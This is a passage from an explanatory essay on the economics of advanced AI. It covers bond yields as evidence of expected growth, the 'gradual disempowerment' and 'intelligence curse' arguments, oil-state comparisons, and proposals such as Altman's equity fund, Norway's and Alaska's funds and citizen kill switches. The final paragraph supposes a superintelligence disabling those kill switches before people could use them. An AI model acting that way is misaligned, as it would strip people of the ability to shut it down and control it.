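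Even people who expect AI to transform the economy disagree about what to own. Anthropic is the fund's largest private holding, and Aschenbrenner compares leading AI laboratories to jet engine makers, which can charge high prices because they have few competitors. In *The Commanding Heights*, Manidis and Roberts (2026) think new models become commodities within months. They expect lasting wealth to go to whoever controls the scarce positions that AI must pass through to be useful. They point out that Gutenberg went bankrupt and that men who never built a locomotive made the great railway fortunes. If they are right, owning shares in today's best laboratory would not be enough to secure lasting wealth.

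Although the man behind the fund expects most of today's wealth to vanish, the fund's own year shows why people hold money. It had borrowed heavily to buy AI stocks. When these fell in July, its lenders wanted more security, and it didn't have enough cash to provide it, so it sold about $16 billion of shares at a discount within 36 hours. About a day later the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, left interest rates unchanged, and the shares the fund had sold rose by 15 to 29 percent. Dina puts the fund's third-quarter loss at 65 percent after fees, although it was still up 88.5 percent for the year to September.

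### What interest rates reveal

Aschenbrenner expects long-term bonds to be "wiped out", and a standard piece of economics explains why they might be. If people expect to be much richer in ten years, they have little reason to save now and good reason to borrow. If nearly everyone wants to borrow, interest rates have to rise until enough people are willing to lend. In a simple form, known as the Ramsey rule,

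r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, and g is the growth people expect in their consumption. ρ (rho) measures their impatience, and θ (theta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal as they get richer. With ρ at 1 percent and θ at 1, the rule gives these results for a bond that makes a single payment in thirty years, worth $1,000 at today's prices:

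| Expected growth per year | Real interest rate | Price of the bond today |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | $412 |
| 10% | 11% | $44 |
| 30% | 31% | $0.30 |

An investor who bought the government bond at $412 would lose almost everything if the market came to expect 30 percent growth for the next thirty years, even if the government paid every dollar it promised.

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlin used this logic in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* to test whether investors expect transformative AI. They added that fear of extinction would also push rates up, since people have less reason to save for a future they don't expect to see. High rates could therefore reflect either expected growth or fear of extinction, but low rates would be evidence against both. Comparing countries, they found that long-term real rates tend to be higher where people expect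 faster growth. They concluded in 2023 that investors were not expecting transformative AI soon.

Later evidence also gives little sign that investors expect explosive growth. In late 2025, ten-year American government bonds that protect investors against inflation paid a little under 2 percent a year, far below what the rule implies for such growth. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, 2025) found that long-term bond yields tended to fall around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024, although the simple theory says that good news about growth should raise them. In September 2026 the Federal Reserve raised its short-term rate for the first time in three years, but only by a quarter of a percentage point, and a central bank's short-term rate reveals little about what investors expect over thirty years.

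Low interest rates do not prove that investors expect little from AI. In the Ramsey rule, g is the growth of savers' own consumption, not of the whole economy. If a worker expects AI to halve her income over the next ten years, her g is about −7 percent a year, and she will want to save even if the return is negative. Interest rates could therefore be ordinary in an economy where a few owners expect enormous gains and everyone else fears for their jobs. Investors who do expect explosive growth may also be unable to borrow enough to move the market, and trying can go badly, as it did for Aschenbrenner's fund in July. High rates would be ambiguous too, because companies that borrow to build data centres push rates up whether or not anyone expects superintelligence. Investment in AI data centres and software already accounted for about three-quarters of American growth in the first quarter of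 2026.

Bonds also offer a rough test of Musk's prediction, since anyone who lends for thirty years is counting on dollars to have value well after 2036. A bond that pays $1,000 in thirty years and yields 4 percent costs $308. If buyers thought there was an even chance that dollars would be worthless by then, they would pay only half as much, and the yield would rise to about 6.4 percent. Many other things could explain a rise of that size, so bond prices can't rule out a substantial risk that money will end. But buyers who were 99 percent sure that dollars would be worthless would pay about $3, a yield of about 21 percent, and the American government can still borrow for thirty years at a small fraction of that rate.

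## Why institutions have served people, and plans to keep them doing so

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states, firms and markets could all stop serving most people even if no AI ever tried to seize power. A government could, for example, keep paying its bondholders long after it had stopped paying for schools. Its courts, currency and elections might all continue but do little for most of its citizens.

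Kulveit and colleagues think people keep these institutions serving them partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking or boycotting a shop. But they think it probably matters more that institutions can't run without people, and so have to treat them reasonably well. This dependence is easy to overlook because every economy so far has needed people.

### What states, firms and markets need from people

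Suppose a state spends $150,000 on a girl's education, which raises the tax she will pay over her life by $250,000 in today's money. Even a ruler who didn't care about her would pay for it. If AI did the work she trained for, she would pay no extra tax and the state would lose its $150,000.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine focus on this kind of incentive in *The Intelligence Curse*. They accept that parents may always prefer human teachers, but argue that the state would still have less reason to pay for them. The same reasoning applies to employers. Silicon Valley companies gave programmers free meals and did their laundry because rivals were trying to hire them.

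| | What it needs from people | What people have gained | What could replace people |
|---|---|---|---|
| **States** | Taxes, soldiers, officials | Schools, courts, the vote | Taxes on AI companies, drones, automated offices |
| **Firms** | Workers | Wages, decent conditions | AI agents and robots |
| **Markets** | Buyers | Goods that people want | Purchases by companies and AIs |

Soldiers can also protect people by refusing orders. In August 1991, Soviet troops declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days. Drones might not refuse such orders. Drago and Laine also cite research on the ancient world, where bronze was so scarce that only a small chariot-riding elite could fight with it. Iron was common enough to arm whole armies, and power and wealth then spread more widely. Automated weapons could have the opposite effect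 if only a few people controlled them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people's deliberate controls over institutions would weaken too. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the American economy, but people can spend mainly because they earn. Voters could try to protect jobs by law, but companies that profit from replacing workers could spend some of the profit on lobbying, as tobacco companies did for decades. The researchers therefore doubt that healthy institutions would correct the others.

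Competition could push even well-meaning leaders the same way. Suppose two countries start with equal economies, each would grow by 30 percent a year if it reinvested everything, and growth falls in proportion to the share of output spent on its people. A country that spends 20 percent on them grows by 24 percent a year, and one that spends 2 percent grows by 29.4 percent. After twenty years, the economy of the country that spends less is 2.3 times as large as the other's. The more generous country's economy is still 74 times its original size, so its people may not mind being behind unless the other country uses its larger economy to build weapons.

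Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a harsher outcome. People might live comfortably but have almost no say in what the economy does. Or AI companies might bid up the price of land and energy until people could no longer afford necessities.

### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already get most of their money without needing productive citizens. Political scientists call them rentier states because they live on rents from a resource such as oil. Drago and Laine report in *The Intelligence Curse* that Saudi Arabia gets 75 percent of its state revenue this way. In the average rich country, taxes on companies supplied 11.5 percent of revenue in 2022. Drago and Laine expect that share to grow as AI companies replace workers as the main source of tax.

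In *Why do some resource-abundant countries succeed while others do not?*, Torvik (2009) notes that resource-rich countries grew more slowly on average over four decades. He finds the differences among them more interesting, since some, such as Norway and Botswana, succeeded while others, such as Nigeria and Venezuela, did not.

Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources, and each had had the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, found that oil-rich autocrats built welfare states when they faced a credible threat of revolt. Oman's sultan had spent his first years in power fighting a rebellion.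 If that explanation is right, AI could also remove this reason to build welfare states, because surveillance and drones would make revolts easier to stop.

Norway is the most hopeful case. By early 2025 its oil fund was worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. *Oil Wealth Dissatisfaction and Political Trust in Norway* (Listhaug, 2005) describes how the state kept control of the oil by taking part in production and taxing it heavily. When Norway found oil, it had already been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and working courts. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. That is encouraging for countries that are democracies when AGI arrives.

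But Norway is an easier test than AGI would be. Only about 30 percent of its state revenue comes from oil, so it still needs its nurses and engineers, and the taxes they pay. Its record shows that a democracy can share a windfall, but not that it would keep sharing if it needed nothing from its people.

Qatar comes closer to that condition, but it fits the argument badly. Nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, who do most of the work and have few rights. Citizens, whose labour the state could largely do without, get free healthcare and secure government jobs. Being needed is evidently neither enough to secure good treatment nor necessary for it. Still, citizens have little say in how they are governed, so their position resembles the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

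Drago and Laine think AI would tempt governments more than oil does. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries. They also need people to pump the oil, guard it and run the state it funds.

### How AI companies could overshadow governments

Unlike oil, which usually belongs to states, AI systems belong mostly to companies. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes how such companies could break democratic institutions, a catastrophe it presents as possible but not likely.

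Carvalho's scenario begins with governments that badly want growth and fear falling behind their rivals, so they give AI companies looser rules than everyone else. The companies use this advantage to buy up other industries, such as energy and logistics. Because AI matters to national security, they also become partners of the security services. Eventually an AI company could punish a whole country by cutting it off from software that its hospitals and factories depend on. Carvalho compares this to a national strike, except that the power to withhold something essential has passed from workers to the owners of AI.

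The owners would then have little reason to pay for public education or a basic income. Carvalho argues that rich countries built their welfare states to prevent socialist revolutions, and that revolution threatens people less when they have robot guards. He imagines the rich withdrawing into "isolated palace households" and losing sympathy for everyone else. He also fears that people would stop learning difficult skills once AI outcompeted them, which would make human productivity collapse and might even shrink total output.

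The first part of this story depends on a few companies staying far ahead. If rivals could cheaply match the best models, a company that cut off a hospital would just lose a customer. Carvalho accepts this, and competition policy is one of his main remedies. But competition would not restore people's bargaining power, because ten competing AI companies would have no more need for human workers than one would.

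### Votes, law and conscience

Institutions also serve people for reasons other than bargaining power. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Trammell and Ho (2026) point out that every developed country supports many people whose labour has little market value, including the disabled and the elderly. They explain this as an equilibrium in which each taxpayer, however rich, pays because a legal system funded by the others would punish them for stopping. This equilibrium resembles the farmers' rule about land, and it doesn't require the people who receive the money to work.

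Pensions are weak evidence for this, since most taxpayers expect to grow old themselves. Support for people born with severe disabilities is better evidence, because most voters know they will never need it.

Conscience can also protect those who have no power. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people could become like cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. In 1822 the British Parliament made it a crime to treat cattle cruelly, though cattle could not vote or strike. The law was a victory for moral conviction, but people kept eating beef. Such protection tends to stop where the powerful would have to give up a great deal.

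People also have votes, which count the same whether or not the voter has a job. Astral Codex Ten expects existing democracies to last for at least a while after cheap AI labour removes a major reason for governing well. Voters could use that time to pass laws that are hard to repeal. They would still need officials to count the votes honestly and security forces to accept the result.

AI might even make those forces more reliable. If developers trained police robots to refuse illegal orders, a coup could be harder than it was in 1991, when the outcome depended on the courage of a few officers. But whoever controlled the training could instead teach the robots to obey one person.

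Citizens could use AI too. A retired nurse's AI could read a 2,000-page bill overnight, find the clause that cuts her pension and put her in touch with everyone else affected. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates like this, and Krier's bargaining agents would do similar work. But lobbyists would also have AI, and the people in Anthropic's trading experiment did not seem to notice when their agent was the weaker one.

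*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes a different criticism, that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume AI will keep progressing without interruption. Whether voters could interrupt it depends partly on which jobs are automated first. If AI put a quarter of voters out of work while governments still depended on human soldiers and officials, those voters might be able to slow AI down or tax it heavily. They would have much less leverage if AI replaced the soldiers and officials first.

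These replies make disempowerment look less inevitable than Drago and Laine suggest. But votes, law and conscience have nearly always operated in societies that needed most of their people, so there is little evidence of how well they would work in a society that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the loss of human influence.

### Who would control the capital

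Any plan to support people without wages needs funding, and governments now rely mainly on taxes on earnings and consumption. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) warn that these taxes may become irrelevant one after another as AGI systems come to produce most of the value and use more of the resources. Wage taxes raise little when few people earn wages, as do sales taxes on groceries when most spending goes on data centres. That leaves capital to tax, which Trammell and Patel also wanted to do.

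Trammell and Ho sort the main proposals by how much control they give people over the capital itself.

| Proposal | What people get | Their control over capital |
|---|---|---|
| **Universal basic income** | Regular cash from the state | Only through voting for the politicians who tax and regulate firms |
| **Sovereign wealth fund** | Dividends or public services from shares the state owns | Through a state that can vote as a shareholder |
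| **Universal basic capital** | Shares of their own | Direct votes and dividends, wherever the company moves |
| **Basic capital with kill switches** | Machines of their own that they can shut down | Physical control |

(Universal basic services, in which the state supplies things like food and housing directly, differ mainly in what people receive.)

Kulveit and colleagues explain that control matters because, if the state became the main distributor of AI wealth, citizens would depend on its payments and it would no longer need their taxes. A government could then silence a protester by threatening to stop her income.

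People could also buy shares with a basic income, which would leave the choice to them. Trammell and Ho give some reasons why the state might provide capital instead: many people might save too little, wide ownership might protect everyone from a few very rich people with private armies of drones, and a large fund can make investments that small savers can't.

### Altman's fund

Sam Altman wanted to "make everybody an owner", as he put it in GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022). *Moore's Law for Everything* (Altman, 2021) sets out his plan for an American Equity Fund. Large companies would give the fund shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value every year. Landowners would pay it cash worth 2.5 percent of the value of their land. The fund would distribute the shares and cash to all citizens over 18.

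ForkLog reports his figures. He put American companies at $50 trillion and private land at $30 trillion, and expected both to roughly double within ten years. With 250 million adults, that gives:

| | Value after ten years | Tax per year | Per adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Companies** | $100 trillion | $2.5 trillion | $10,000 in shares |
| **Land** | $60 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $6,000 in cash |
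| **Total** | $160 trillion | $4 trillion | $16,000 |

Altman's own estimate was $13,500. A fall in land prices could account for most of the gap. Suppose land earns rent worth 5 percent of its price. Buyers who still want 5 percent after paying the tax need rent worth 7.5 percent, so the price falls by a third, to $40 trillion. The payment is then $14,000. At the new prices, a woman with a $200,000 plot would owe $5,000 a year and gain $9,000 overall, while a pensioner with an $800,000 plot would lose $6,000.

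Under the tax on companies, existing shareholders would keep 97.5 percent of their stake each year, so after 27 years they would own about half (0.975²⁷ ≈ 0.5). Citizens would own the other half if they kept their shares.

Many people would probably sell the shares that Altman's fund gave them. Altman wanted people to use the money however they liked, and someone who can't pay her rent needs cash more than shares. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies, and many soon sold the vouchers for very little. Selling would do less harm under Altman's plan, because anyone who sold this year's shares would get more next year, unless she could sell her future payments too. The law could prevent that, and Trammell and Ho note that Americans may not borrow against their Social Security.

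Another option is to ban the sale of the shares themselves, which keeps ownership in the community. In 1971 Congress gave Alaska Natives shares in new corporations that they could not sell for twenty years. Before the ban expired, Congress extended it for each corporation unless its shareholders voted to lift it.

Gale, a tax economist, liked the spirit of the plan but worried that investors could avoid the tax by moving their money into gold, art or yachts. Altman replied that companies are easier to tax than people because they have a share price. But companies could still move abroad or split up to stay too small to be taxed. Splitting up would be especially easy for a company whose staff were all copies of an AI.

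### Public funds in Norway and Alaska

The state owns Norway's fund, and citizens hold no shares in it. Under a guideline that politicians have mostly followed, the government may spend about 3 percent of the fund's value a year. On $300,000 per person, that is $9,000 each, which goes into the ordinary budget for things like hospitals. Because citizens can't sell their part of the fund, they can't squander it or be talked out of it.

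Alaska saves part of its oil income in a similar fund but pays each resident a yearly cash dividend. American politicians have proposed something like this for AI. Nolan (2026), in *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?*, reports that President Trump and OpenAI favoured having AI companies voluntarily donate perhaps 1 to 5 percent of their shares. Fortune (2026) describes OpenAI's version as a national fund that would invest across the AI economy and pay the returns to citizens. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would instead force AI companies to hand over 50 percent of their shares, with voting rights and board seats.

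OpenAI was then worth more than $850 billion. A 5 percent gift would be worth $42.5 billion, or $125 for each of about 340 million Americans. At Norway's rate of spending, it would pay each of them less than $4 a year. Sanders's 50 percent would pay about $37 a year. If the company became a hundred times more valuable, the 5 percent gift would pay $375 a year, which would not replace anyone's wages. A fund would need about $102 trillion to hold as much for each American as Norway's holds for each Norwegian. Donations from a few AI companies could start such a fund, but reaching that size would take something closer to Altman's yearly tax.

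Nolan adds that neither plan settles who would run the fund, and that the Trump and Sanders versions differ in how much control the government would have. A large passive fund would give people income but little influence over what AI companies did.

### Who would make the owners pay

Each of these claims is only as good as whatever enforces it, and most people could no longer threaten to stop working.

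| | Who holds the claim | Can the holder sell it? | What enforcement depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Altman's fund** | Each adult citizen | The shares, yes; future payments, only if the law allows | A state able and willing to tax AI companies every year |
| **Norway's fund** | The state | Citizens have nothing to sell | A parliament that keeps to its spending rule |
| **Alaska's fund** | The state, which pays residents | Residents have no shares to sell | Legislators who approve the dividend each year |
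| **Kill switches** | Each citizen | Only if the law allows | Switches that nobody else can disable |

Alaska shows how weak such a claim can be even in a democracy. In 2016, after oil revenue fell, the governor cut the dividend by about half, to $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that residents had no right to the full amount unless the legislature approved it. In 2018 Alaskans elected a new governor who promised to restore the old formula, but the legislature has usually approved less than that formula would provide. Residents got less even though they could vote and the state still needed their work. But they have received a dividend every year since 1982, and no governor has dared to abolish it.

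A state can also lose access to shares it legally owns abroad. Norway's fund invests only outside Norway, with much of its money in the United States, so it relies on foreign courts. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves because Russia had invaded Ukraine. This risk matters to most of the world because Altman's fund would pay only American citizens. Kenya could buy shares in American AI companies, as Norway does, but its claim would last only as long as the United States honoured it.

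Kill switches are the only proposal that tries to replace the power to strike. Citizens could use them to shut down the machines if the owners of AI stopped sharing the proceeds. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea might sound cartoonish and include it mainly to illustrate a principle. If 250 million adults each had a switch and one in a million wanted to do serious harm, 250 dangerous people would have one. The threat would also do little to deter a company that could replace its machines within a week, or a superintelligence that could disable the switches before anyone used them.
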